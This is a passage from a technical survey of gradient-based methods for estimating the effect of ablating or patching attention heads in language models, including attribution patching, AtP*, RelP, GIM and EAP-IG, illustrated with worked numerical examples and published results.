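The derivation predates transformers. In the late 1980s, Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, estimated how much a small network's error would rise if they removed a unit. Measuring this directly took a full pass through the training data for each unit, so they instead imagined multiplying each unit's output by a coefficient and used minus the derivative of the error with respect to that coefficient, evaluated at 1. They didn't need to add the coefficients to the network because they used only the derivatives.

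In one test, a network had four inputs but needed only the first. The measured relevance of that input was 5.36, while the estimate was 0.46. Both values were near zero for the other three inputs. The estimate therefore identified the right input but greatly understated its relevance.

Mozer and Smolensky also found that the choice of error metric could make the estimates misleading. In one network, one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of 16 cases, and another handled the single exception. With absolute error, the estimates were 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit higher. Squared error flattens out as the output approaches its target, so the cases the network had learned best contributed almost nothing to the gradient.

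If the metric is the KL divergence from the intact model's own predictions, the first-order estimate is zero for every head, because the divergence reaches its minimum at the intact model and so has zero slope there. Gradient scores need a metric with a nonzero slope at that point, such as the logit difference or the loss on the correct answer.

### Attribution patching

If the replacement value is the head's activation on a contrasting prompt, the formula estimates activation patching. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, gave this version its name, in a write-up of a project from early 2022 at Anthropic. For an ablation, which inserts corrupted activations into the clean run, the predicted change is

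$$\big(r_h^{\text{corrupted}} - r_h^{\text{clean}}\big)\cdot g_h^{\text{clean}} .$$

Nanda mostly worked in the other direction, inserting clean activations into the corrupted run. The predicted effect is then $(r_h^{\text{clean}} - r_h^{\text{corrupted}})\cdot g_h^{\text{corrupted}}$. The two formulas use the same difference in activations but take the gradient from different runs, so they can rank heads differently.

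*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) computed both for models that process images and text. The researchers' metric was the strength of a feature inside the model, such as one for "on top of". For the corrupted run, they replaced the image with an average embedding. The top heads were largely the same in both directions.

A head with a two-dimensional output shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose the head's output is $r = (3, 1)$ and the rest of the model turns an output $z = (z_1, z_2)$ into the metric

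$$M(z) = 2 + 0.8\,z_1 - 0.05\,z_1^2 - 0.2\,z_2 .$$

The intact metric is 3.75 and the gradient at $r$ is $g = (0.5, -0.2)$. That gradient yields an estimate for any replacement value:

| Replacement value $a$ | $r - a$ | Estimate $(r-a)\cdot g$ | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 1.3 | 1.75 |
| Mean: (2, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Contrasting prompt: (−1, 2) | (4, −1) | 2.2 | 3.0 |

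The errors are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.8. They come entirely from the squared term, so they grow with the square of the distance that $z_1$ moves. The estimate is therefore more reliable when the replacement is close to the head's original output. Nanda saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI, where the estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP, where a patch changes much more of the input to later layers.

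### Why the cost does not grow with the number of heads

Training software computes gradients by working backwards from the loss, one layer at a time. To reach the weights of an early layer, it must calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations of every later layer, including the output of each head. Training discards these intermediate derivatives after using them, but attribution patching stores them, so estimating the effect of removing each head then takes only a subtraction and a dot product.

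For a pair of prompts, one forward pass records the clean activations and another records the corrupted ones. A backward pass through one of the two runs gives the gradients. If the replacement value is zero or a mean computed in advance, one forward and one backward pass are enough.

A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the gradient estimate for a prompt pair takes about as much computation as four forward passes. Patching the 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B one at a time would take 5,120 forward passes. The gap widens when researchers also patch each token position separately. Nanda estimates that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, would take 30,000 times as much computation as the gradient estimate. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a sensible researcher would patch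 whole heads first and split only the important ones by position.

Gradients can also estimate the effect of patching the connection from one head to a later one. The estimate is the change in the first head's output multiplied by the gradient at the second head's input. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy scored all the connections in a model this way, with two forward passes and one backward pass, and pruned those with the lowest scores. This outperformed the existing methods of automated circuit discovery, which ran the model again for each patch.

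Gradient scores are quick to compute, but they do not solve the problem of finding sets of heads. In the two toy models from the previous section, the output is linear in each gate when the other gate is fixed, so the gradient estimate equals the exact effect of ablating each head alone. Adding the estimates for a pair therefore gives the same error as adding the exact single-head effects. Within one layer, the sum of the heads' estimates equals the estimate for patching them all together. Across layers, the sum can count the same influence twice, once at the earlier head and again at the later head that passes it on.

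### What absolute values, averages and normalisation change

Michel and colleagues had used the zero-replacement version in 2019 to rank heads for removal. Their importance score is

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial m_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| r_h(x)\cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial r_h(x)}\right| ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the loss on example $x$. It differs from the plain estimate in two ways: it takes the absolute value on each example before averaging, and Michel and colleagues then normalised the scores within each layer.

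They found the absolute value crucial because large positive and negative contributions would otherwise cancel. Suppose removing head A raises the loss by 2 on half the examples and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average change is 0, and the average absolute change is 2. The signed average correctly predicts that removing A will leave the average loss unchanged, but it doesn't show that A affects every example.

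Taking the absolute value hides whether removing a head raises or lowers the loss. If removing head B always raises the loss by 0.5 and removing head C always lowers it by 0.5, both score 0.5. A researcher who prunes the lowest-scoring heads first will keep the harmful head C for as long as the helpful head B. Some real models have harmful heads, including Michel and colleagues' translation model.

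*Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to use the absolute value. It shows that removing several heads of a layer at once raises the average loss by at most the sum of their scores plus a term that grows with the square of their outputs. The loss may rise far less than this if the heads' effects cancel.

Averaging over prompts hides rare effects, whether the scores are signed or absolute. A head that adds 5 to the logit difference on one prompt in a hundred, and nothing on the others, has the same average effect as a head that adds 0.05 on every prompt. Effects can also cancel within a single prompt, because the score sums over token positions before taking the absolute value. A head that helps at one position and hurts at another may therefore score close to zero.

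Michel and colleagues normalised each layer's scores by dividing them by the square root of the sum of their squares. The normalised scores no longer estimate how much the loss would change if a head were removed. For example, if one layer has raw scores of 3 and 4 and another has 0.03 and 0.04, both become 0.6 and 0.8, so the head with a raw score of 0.04 ranks above the one with 3. Normalisation may still be useful for spreading removals across layers.

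### Pruning by score, 2019 to 2025

Michel and colleagues tested the score on a translation model with 288 heads and on BERT with 144. They removed heads in order of increasing score, 10% at a time, without retraining. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's, or about 58 heads from each, with no noticeable loss in performance. Performance dropped sharply when they removed more.

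They also tried removing heads in order of their exact individual effects on translation quality or accuracy. Using the gradient score instead was faster and gave better results. This doesn't show that the score estimates those effects well, because it measures how sensitive the loss is, and the loss can change even when the top answer doesn't. The score also ignores whether removing a head would raise or lower the loss. These differences may make it better suited to choosing many heads for removal.

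The effect of pruning also depends on where the heads are. When Michel and colleagues pruned only the attention that connects the output text to the input text, removing more than 60% of its heads ruined the translations. The model still translated reasonably well, with BLEU scores around 30, when only 20% of the heads remained in either of the other two kinds of attention. They also pruned a smaller translation model at different points in its training. In the first two epochs, quality fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of their importance scores. From the tenth epoch, up to 40% of heads could be removed while the model kept 85–90% of its original BLEU score.

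In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a much larger model, Meta's OPT-66B, which has 66 billion parameters and 64 layers of 72 heads. They measured the exact effect of removing each of its 64 feed-forward networks, but judged it infeasible to run a separate evaluation for each of its 4,608 heads on every task. For the heads they used the absolute gradient score, with the loss on the correct answer as the metric.

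They scored the heads separately for each of 14 language tasks, with zero, one or five solved examples in the prompt, and removed the lowest-scoring heads 10% at a time. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. On two tasks, zero-shot accuracy was higher after removing 70% than before. Removing 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward networks together lowered average zero-shot accuracy by 5 percentage points.

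These results show that a gradient score can find thousands of heads that a set of tasks does not need, but only part of the accuracy curve shows how good the ranking is. On the three tasks where Bansal and colleagues compared several rankings, removing up to 50% of heads barely affected accuracy, even when the ranking came from a different task. At 70%, the choice of ranking mattered more. A ranking from ReCoRD, a reading comprehension task, caused sharp declines on two tests of commonsense reasoning.

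Choi and colleagues also found that BERT's performance dropped sharply once pruning by gradient score passed a certain point. Some of the heads removed in that range attended strongly to words expressing sentiment, which the task required. They proposed combining the score with a measure of how concentrated each head's attention is, and report up to 15.2% better model quality. Their explanation for the drops relies partly on attention patterns, which are weak evidence of what a head contributes, but they measured the gain in quality by actually pruning heads.

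### Comparing estimates with exact effects

Pruning curves test the scores of many heads together. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* also includes a head-by-head comparison on Llama-3.1-70B. The model saw three solved examples and then had to continue an abstract pattern of words, such as AAABAAA followed by B. The study averaged each head's output over clean prompts and patched that average into corrupted prompts, in which random changes had destroyed the pattern. The metric was the probability of the correct answer. This patching is the reverse of an ablation, but the linear approximation is the same.

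The estimates had a Pearson correlation of .983 with the exact patching effects across the heads, but a Spearman correlation of only .60. The two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, their top 50 by 90% and their top 150 by 91%.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the values follow a straight line, and a few very large values can dominate it. Spearman correlation replaces values with ranks, so swapping two unimportant heads counts as much as swapping two important ones. An invented example with six heads shows how far apart the two can be:

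| Head | Exact effect | Estimate | Exact rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6 | 3 |

The Pearson correlation is .997 and the Spearman correlation is .43. The estimates identify both important heads but reverse the order of the other four, although none of those four errors is larger than 0.3. If most of Llama's heads have effects close to zero on this task, small errors will change the ranks of thousands of them while moving few of the top heads. The high overlaps among the top heads fit this explanation.

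Neither correlation shows that the estimates have the right size. If every estimate were half the exact effect, both correlations would still be 1. That error would be harmless when finding the heads that matter most, but it would matter more when reporting how much of a behaviour a head accounts for or comparing an estimate with a fixed threshold.

The weak rank correlation also affects pruning, which removes the lowest-ranked heads first. Each mistake among those heads is small, but a researcher who removes 70% of a model's heads makes many such mistakes at once.

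*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* then used attribution patching in 16 other models, but cautioned that a check on one model does not establish the same accuracy in others. It also tested the rankings by ablating heads in all 17 models. Zeroing the top-ranked 12.5% of heads lowered accuracy by an average of 42.6 percentage points more than zeroing the same number of random heads. This supports the top of the rankings, but not the estimated effect of each head.

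The estimate's accuracy varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and exact patching effects in two robot-control models, for layers rather than single heads. In GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was .946 and the Spearman correlation was .972. In π0.5, they were .089 and .097, neither distinguishable from zero. Accuracy can differ even on the same task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), which proposes a second-order correction, treats the plain estimate as accurate for GPT-2 small on IOI but unreliable for Pythia-410M. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that the field still considers the adequacy of the first-order approximation an open problem.

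Nanda recommends ranking every head by its gradient estimate, then actually patching the top candidates. A false positive requires one extra forward pass per prompt. A false negative is more serious because an important head with a low score is never patched, and Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching systematically produces such false negatives.

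## Which important heads does the gradient estimate miss, and why?

Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which attribution patching gives an important component a score near zero. In one, an attention weight has saturated, so its slope in the intact model poorly predicts the effect of a patch. In the other, a component affects the output by several routes whose effects nearly cancel. They designed a repair for each problem and called the combined method AtP*.

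### Saturated attention

A head's attention pattern comes from vectors called queries and keys, which the head computes at every position from the residual stream. The query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ give a score $a_{ij}$, which is their dot product up to a scaling factor. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{a_{ik}}} .$$

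When one attention score is far above the others, its weight is close to 1 and barely changes with small changes in the score. But patching a query or key can change the score a lot.

Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions with scores of 8 and 0. The weight on the first position is 0.9997, and its slope is only 0.000335 per unit of score. A patched key then lowers the first score to −2, and the weight falls to 0.119. If moving all the attention from the second position to the first adds 4 to the logit difference, the patch lowers the logit difference by $4 \times 0.880 = 3.52$, but the gradient estimate of that drop is $4 \times 10 \times 0.000335 = 0.013$.

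The estimate can also be too high. If both scores start at 0, the slope is 0.25, its maximum. Lowering the first score to −10 moves the weight from 0.5 to almost 0, so the exact effect is 2, but the estimate is 10. This false positive matters less, because patching will correct it.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on the open model Pythia-12B with a prompt asking which country a city is in. Many of the components that the method ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights substantially.

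### Recomputing the softmax

The repair calculates the change in the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For queries, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt and store its queries. Attribution patching already includes this run.
2. Combine these queries with the keys from the clean prompt and apply the softmax. This gives the attention weights that each patched query would produce.
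3. Subtract the clean attention weights.
4. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

For the patched key in the example, the same calculation gives a change in weight of −0.880 and an effect of 3.52. This effect is exact because everything after the softmax was linear. In a real model, the later layers still add error.

Keys are harder because one key affects the weights of every query that can attend to it. Recomputing the whole softmax for each patched key would take work that grows with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that patching one key changes only one score per query, so the other weights stay in the same ratio to each other. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the patch lowers the first to 0.2, the other two keep their ratio of 3 to 2 and rise to 0.48 and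 0.32. With this shortcut, the work grows with the square of the length, as in ordinary attention. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

### Effects that nearly cancel

A head affects the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that use what it added. Suppose that ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 5 from the logit difference, but a later head that had been opposing that contribution responds by restoring 4.5, so the exact effect is 0.5. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, at 4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, which is 90% too small.

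The repair, GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation by removing one layer at a time from the backward pass. It sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, which eliminates every route through the layer, and then calculates the usual estimate $\hat I_\ell(n)$ for each component $n$. After doing this for all $L$ layers, it averages the absolute values:

$$\hat c(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|\right].$$

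The divisor is $L-1$ because removing a component's own layer always gives zero.

Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the opposing head is the only indirect route. Removing the opposing head's layer leaves the direct effect of 5, removing the ablated head's own layer gives 0, and removing any of the other 22 gives 0.05. The score is $(5 + 22 \times 0.05)/23 = 0.27$. This is over five times the plain estimate but only about half the exact effect, and it would be lower with more layers. GradDrop is therefore better for choosing which components to patch than for estimating how much they matter. It also discards the sign of the effect.

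GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results can cut the cost to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$ passes.

To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues looked at three neurons in Pythia-12B that plain attribution patching badly underestimated and GradDrop ranked higher. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

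### Which repairs help when a whole head is ablated

| Repair | Components it can correct | Extra cost per prompt pair |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the softmax | Queries and keys only | Under two forward passes |
| GradDrop | All, including whole-head outputs | One backward pass per layer |

Saturated attention in later heads can distort the gradient estimate for a whole head. Ablating the head changes the queries and keys of later heads, and if their attention is saturated, the gradient misses that part of the effect. Neither repair recovers it, because GradDrop can only remove gradient routes, and recomputing the softmax covers only patches made directly to a query or key. Ablation instead replaces the head's result vector, which the head computes after its own softmax. *When Attribution Patching Lies* attributes most of the error to nonlinearity downstream of the patched component.

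Patching a query or key tests only whether the model's behaviour depends on where the head attends. Ablating the head replaces its result vector, which removes everything the head contributes, including the information it copies.

### Results on Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They treated each head's query, key, value and output at each token position as a separate component, and ran separate tests on MLP neurons. The metric was the negative log-probability of the correct token. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest exact effects, including both the initial estimates and the patching of candidates one by one.

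Attribution patching needed less compute than every alternative tested, including patching components in random order, patching random subsets and patching fixed blocks. AtP* usually found the last few important components sooner than attribution patching did. Most of its improvement for attention components on the city prompt came from recomputing the softmax. But the false negatives were a small minority. Finding 90% of the most important components with AtP*, instead of all of them, no longer required searching far down its ranking.

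Attribution patching kept its advantage on two unrelated passages of ordinary text, though it was somewhat less effective there. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompt pairs, because near-cancellation tends to occur on particular prompts. They recommend full AtP* for a single prompt pair and only the softmax repair for attention components averaged over many pairs. For components that do not feed straight into a nonlinearity, they recommend plain attribution patching over many pairs. A whole head's output is one of these components, so a researcher ranking heads for ablation over a large set of prompts may gain little from either repair.

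These tests measured how well the methods rank components, not whether the estimated effects had the right size. AtP* also did notably worse on IOI when Kramár and colleagues patched clean activations into the corrupted run instead of the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### A bound on what the ranking missed

Even the repaired estimates come with no guarantee, so Kramár and colleagues also propose a statistical test of how large a missed effect could be. The researcher sets aside the top-ranked components (1,024 in the paper's examples) to patch individually, then patches random subsets of the rest, including each component with a probability of 1% or 3%. For each component, the test compares the average change in the metric when the subset includes it with the average when it does not. If effects are additive, the difference $d$ is an unbiased estimate of the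 component's own effect.

Statistical tests usually start from the assumption that there is no effect. This one assumes that a component has an effect of at least some size $\theta$, and asks whether the data rule that out. It uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the two groups are equally variable:

$$t = \frac{\theta - |d|}{s},$$

where $s$ is the standard error of $d$. Suppose $d = 0.02$ and $s = 0.01$, with a large number of samples. For $\theta = 0.05$, $t$ is 3, and the chance of a result at least that extreme is about 0.1%. The lowest $\theta$ that the test rules out with 99% confidence is about 0.043. The bound for all the remaining components is the highest such value among them.

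More samples tighten the bound, and each sample needs only one prompt pair, so over a large set of prompts the test can take much less compute than patching 1,024 components on every pair. But the test assumes that the subset effects are roughly normally distributed and that effects roughly add up. Kramár and colleagues show that if pairs of components interact, the bias in $d$ equals the component's total interaction with the others multiplied by the sampling probability.

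The bound also applies only to a component's individual effect, averaged over prompts, so it can't rule out redundant heads, which exact single ablation misses too, or a head that matters only when one particular name appears.

### RelP: changing the backward rules

AtP* adds calculations to the ordinary gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, instead replace the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. They multiply this coefficient by the same difference in activations. The backward pass follows different rules in certain operations:

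- **Normalisation:** the backward pass treats the factor that rescales the residual stream as a constant.
- **Activation functions:** GELU, the function in GPT-2's MLPs, multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. The backward pass holds $\Phi(x)$ constant.
- **Gated MLPs:** where the network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, the backward pass halves the gradient to avoid counting the input twice.

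Linear operations keep their ordinary gradients.

The activation rule shows why a less accurate derivative can give a better estimate. At $x = -1$, GELU's output is −0.159. Its true slope there is −0.083, so the gradient estimates the contribution of $x$, compared with an input of 0, as $-1 \times -0.083 = +0.083$. This has the wrong sign. Holding $\Phi(-1) = 0.159$ constant gives $-1 \times 0.159 = -0.159$, which is exact. (It is exact only when the replacement is 0. For other replacement values, it is another approximation.)

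Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact activation patching on 100 IOI prompts. They scored the outputs of whole attention layers and MLPs, not individual heads. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Model | Attention, plain gradient | Attention, RelP | MLP, plain gradient | MLP, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.551 | 0.993 |
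| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.507 | 0.967 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.501 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.717 | 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |

RelP improves on the plain gradient by a large margin for MLPs but mostly by a small one for attention, where the plain gradient was already accurate in six of the eight models. For attention, RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 small and much better in GPT-2 large, but its estimates for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, still correlated only moderately with the exact effects. In these experiments, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use the rule that treats attention weights as constants, so their backward pass goes through the softmax as usual and the saturation problem remains.

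RelP needs the same number of passes as attribution patching.

### GIM: estimating joint effects

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) also changes the backward rules, but its method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), aims to estimate what would happen if several interacting parts changed together.

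They focus on a kind of redundancy inside a single head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Lowering one score shifts attention to the other position, and the head's output stays the same. The derivative of the model's output $y$ with respect to one score shows the same effect:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

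where $A_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$ and $g_j$ is the derivative of $y$ with respect to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight have the same $g$, every term in the sum is zero or tiny. Unlike in the saturation example, the small gradient is roughly correct about the effect of changing one score alone.

With scores of 4, 4 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0, the head's output is 0.991. Setting one of the high scores to 0 lowers the output by 0.009, and setting both to 0 lowers it by 0.324. GIM increases the gradient in such cases by recomputing the softmax during the backward pass with the scores divided by 2 (a temperature of 2). This spreads the weights more evenly, giving more weight to positions with different information. In the example, the product in the formula rises from 0.0045 to 0.030.

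GIM also treats the rescaling factor in normalisation as a constant, as RelP does. Otherwise, part of a component's estimated effect would cancel, because removing the component makes normalisation amplify the others. Finally, GIM halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, including queries by keys and attention weights by values. Edin and colleagues give the example of an input of 3, a query of $3 \times 4 = 12$ and a key of $3 \times 5 = 15$. Their product is 180, so setting the input to 0 lowers it by 180, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimated drop of 360.

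Edin and colleagues tested GIM on connections between components, using four language models from the MIB benchmark. The benchmark's CPR metric is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching of connections and 1.56 for a version that takes more compute because it averages gradients at several points. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1. GIM's circuits scored higher because they left out connections that work against the right answer, which gave them a higher logit difference than the full model.

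CMD measures how far the circuits are from matching the full model, so lower scores are better. GIM scored 0.07, nearly the same as ordinary attribution patching at 0.08. CMD ignores the sign of each connection's score when choosing the circuit, so Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM may be strongest at distinguishing helpful connections from harmful ones. They also object that CMD penalises methods that correctly identify harmful connections.

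The benchmark also had results for exact patching of single connections on three combinations of model and task. GIM's CPR was slightly lower than that of exact patching in one case (2.24 against 2.30) and much higher in the other two (2.02 against 1.21, and 2.47 against 0.85). This makes sense if GIM estimates something other than individual effects. Its scores may be less suitable for predicting the result of ablating one head than for finding a circuit.

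The estimate of the joint effect is also rough. GIM assumes that all interacting attention scores change together, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. Halving the gradient assumes that a component affects both factors of a product equally, but a head's output may affect a later query much more than it affects the corresponding key.

### A model where the estimates failed

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports a case where plain attribution patching failed almost completely. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The study altered the instructions, for example by using synonyms, reversing directions or deleting the text, then patched activations from the original instruction into the run with the altered one. The metric was the error in the model's prediction of the recorded movement.

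The estimates were accurate for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, where their correlation with the exact effects was near zero ($r = 0.089$, $p = 0.490$). If there were no linear relationship, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about half the time.

The largest errors in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". In four layers, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were strongly negative. The study suggests a threshold or saturation effect but did not test for one. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, which was still not statistically significant, and barely changed the Pearson correlation. Estimates were also too small in many other cases, especially in early layers, where a change passes through more nonlinear operations before it reaches the output.

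The study patched each attention layer's output after the output projection, where the heads' contributions have already been summed. Replacing a whole layer's output is a larger change than replacing one head's, so the linear approximation may hold better for single heads, which the study did not measure. It also did not try AtP*, RelP or GIM on either model.

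## When are more accurate estimates worth their extra cost?

AtP*, RelP and GIM all correct estimates made around the unpatched model. Other methods take gradients at several points between the unpatched and ablated models, or measure how quickly the gradient changes. These methods need more passes, which a researcher could use for real ablations instead, so they are worthwhile only if they take less compute than measuring the effect directly.

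### The exact effect as an integral

Attribution patching assumes that the metric's slope stays constant as a head's gate falls from 1 to 0. Adding up the actual slopes along the way removes that assumption. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\Delta_h = M(m_h=1) - M(m_h=0) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial m_h}\,dm_h = (r_h-a_h)\cdot\int_0^1 g_h(m)\,dm ,$$

where $g_h(m)$ is the gradient with respect to the head's blended output when its gate is at $m$ and all other gates are at 1. Attribution patching uses the single value $g_h(1)$ in place of the whole integral, which is the crudest approximation available. Averaging the gradient over several points on the line does better, and the average approaches the exact effect as the number of points grows. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced this technique, called integrated gradients, in 2017 to find which parts of an input a network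 relies on.

In the earlier example of a head with a two-dimensional output, replacing $(3, 1)$ with $(-1, 2)$ lowers the metric by 3.0, but the gradient at the real output gives an estimate of 2.2. The gradient at the midpoint between the two outputs is $(0.7, -0.2)$, which gives exactly 3.0 because the slope in this example changes at a constant rate. The saturated head needs gradients at more points. Its attention score fell by 10, which lowered the logit difference by 3.52, but a single gradient gave an estimate of 0.013. Splitting the fall into five equal intervals and averaging the gradients at their midpoints gives an estimate of 3.57.

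Integrating for each head separately takes a lot of compute. For Llama-3.1-8B, *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that ten points per head require 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 GPU-days per task. Patching the head directly gives the same quantity exactly, in one forward pass.

### Moving every component at once

Hanna's method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), avoids this cost by moving all the components together. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, describe it for connections, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies the same formula to whole components, including heads. It has three steps:

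1. Blend the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, usually five.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on each blend, and average the gradients at each component.
3. Multiply each average by the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts.

The method scores every head in the model using five forward and backward passes, plus the runs that record the activations. It also works with KL divergence, whose gradient is zero in the intact model but not on blended inputs.

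The price is that the score no longer measures any one head's effect. In the two toy models, suppose that both gates rise together from 0 to 1, and call their shared value $t$. For the cooperating heads, the slope with respect to the first gate is $t$. For the redundant heads it is $1-t$. Both average 1/2, so every head scores 1/2 in both models, and each pair of scores adds up to the joint effect of 1. The exact single-head effects are 1 in the cooperating model and 0 in the redundant one. Moving the gates together can therefore reveal redundant heads that real single ablations miss, although it cannot tell redundancy from cooperation. (EAP-IG follows this pattern only roughly, because blending the embeddings does not move each head's output in a straight line.)

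Hanna and colleagues compared circuits built with plain attribution patching, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as the plain method's. The gap was widest on subject–verb agreement, where the plain method's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections. They lacked the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP-IG scored highly. On IOI, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when the methods used the logit difference, while circuits from exact patching passed 0.8.

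EAP-IG's better circuits did not come from more accurate estimates. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and the difference between the two methods was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Its scores had a higher Pearson correlation with exact patching on every task, but ranked the full set of connections less accurately. Its ranking agreed better with exact patching only among roughly the top 50 connections.

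Three blends worked about as well as 50. An even simpler method, which averages the gradients from the clean and corrupted runs, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit seems to come from computing the gradient at a second point, so researchers can get much of the improvement in their circuits with one extra backward pass.

### Bending the path

Near the two ends of the line, the gradient is often close to zero. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) call this a saturation effect and propose a curved path that avoids these regions. The path starts at the clean activation, and each step moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output under the corrupted activation. The method then averages the gradients along the path and multiplies the result by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

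If the metric doesn't change over part of the line, that part should contribute nothing to the integral, so flat stretches don't cause an error. Their only harm is that a method with five points may waste some of them there. The curved path also loses the guarantee of exactness. On a curve, each gradient has to be multiplied by the small step taken at that point, not by the difference between the endpoints. Every step in EAP-GP has length 1, so nothing ensures that the path ends at the corrupted activation.

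The method can still be useful for finding circuits. With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's connections removed, the IOI circuit it found had a faithfulness of 80.1%, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for the plain gradient. The method took 232.5 seconds, EAP-IG took 49.7 and the plain gradient took 12.6.

### Correcting for curvature

*When Attribution Patching Lies* returns to the effect of one head at a time. Instead of sampling more points, it measures how fast the gradient changes at the first one. Write $d_h = r_h - a_h$ for the change in the head's output, and $H_h$ for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that output. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

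$$\Delta_h = d_h\cdot g_h \;-\; \tfrac12\, d_h^\top H_h\, d_h \;+\; \text{remainder}.$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate and the second is the correction. In the two-dimensional example, $d = (4, -1)$ and the only nonzero second derivative is $-0.1$, so $d^\top H d = -1.6$. The correction adds 0.8 to the estimate of 2.2, which gives the exact effect of 3.0.

For a head with 128 output numbers, the Hessian has 16,384 entries, but the formula uses only its product with $d_h$. A first backward pass gives the gradient $g_h$. A second pass differentiates the single number $g_h\cdot d_h$, which gives this Hessian-vector product without building the matrix.

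The remainder grows with the cube of the distance moved, so a distant replacement value can still cause large errors. The multi-step version divides the line into $K$ equal steps and applies the second-order formula at the start of each. Suppose that the Hessian changes by at most $L_3$ for each unit of distance. The error of one step is then at most $L_3(\lVert d_h\rVert/K)^3/6$, and $K$ steps give

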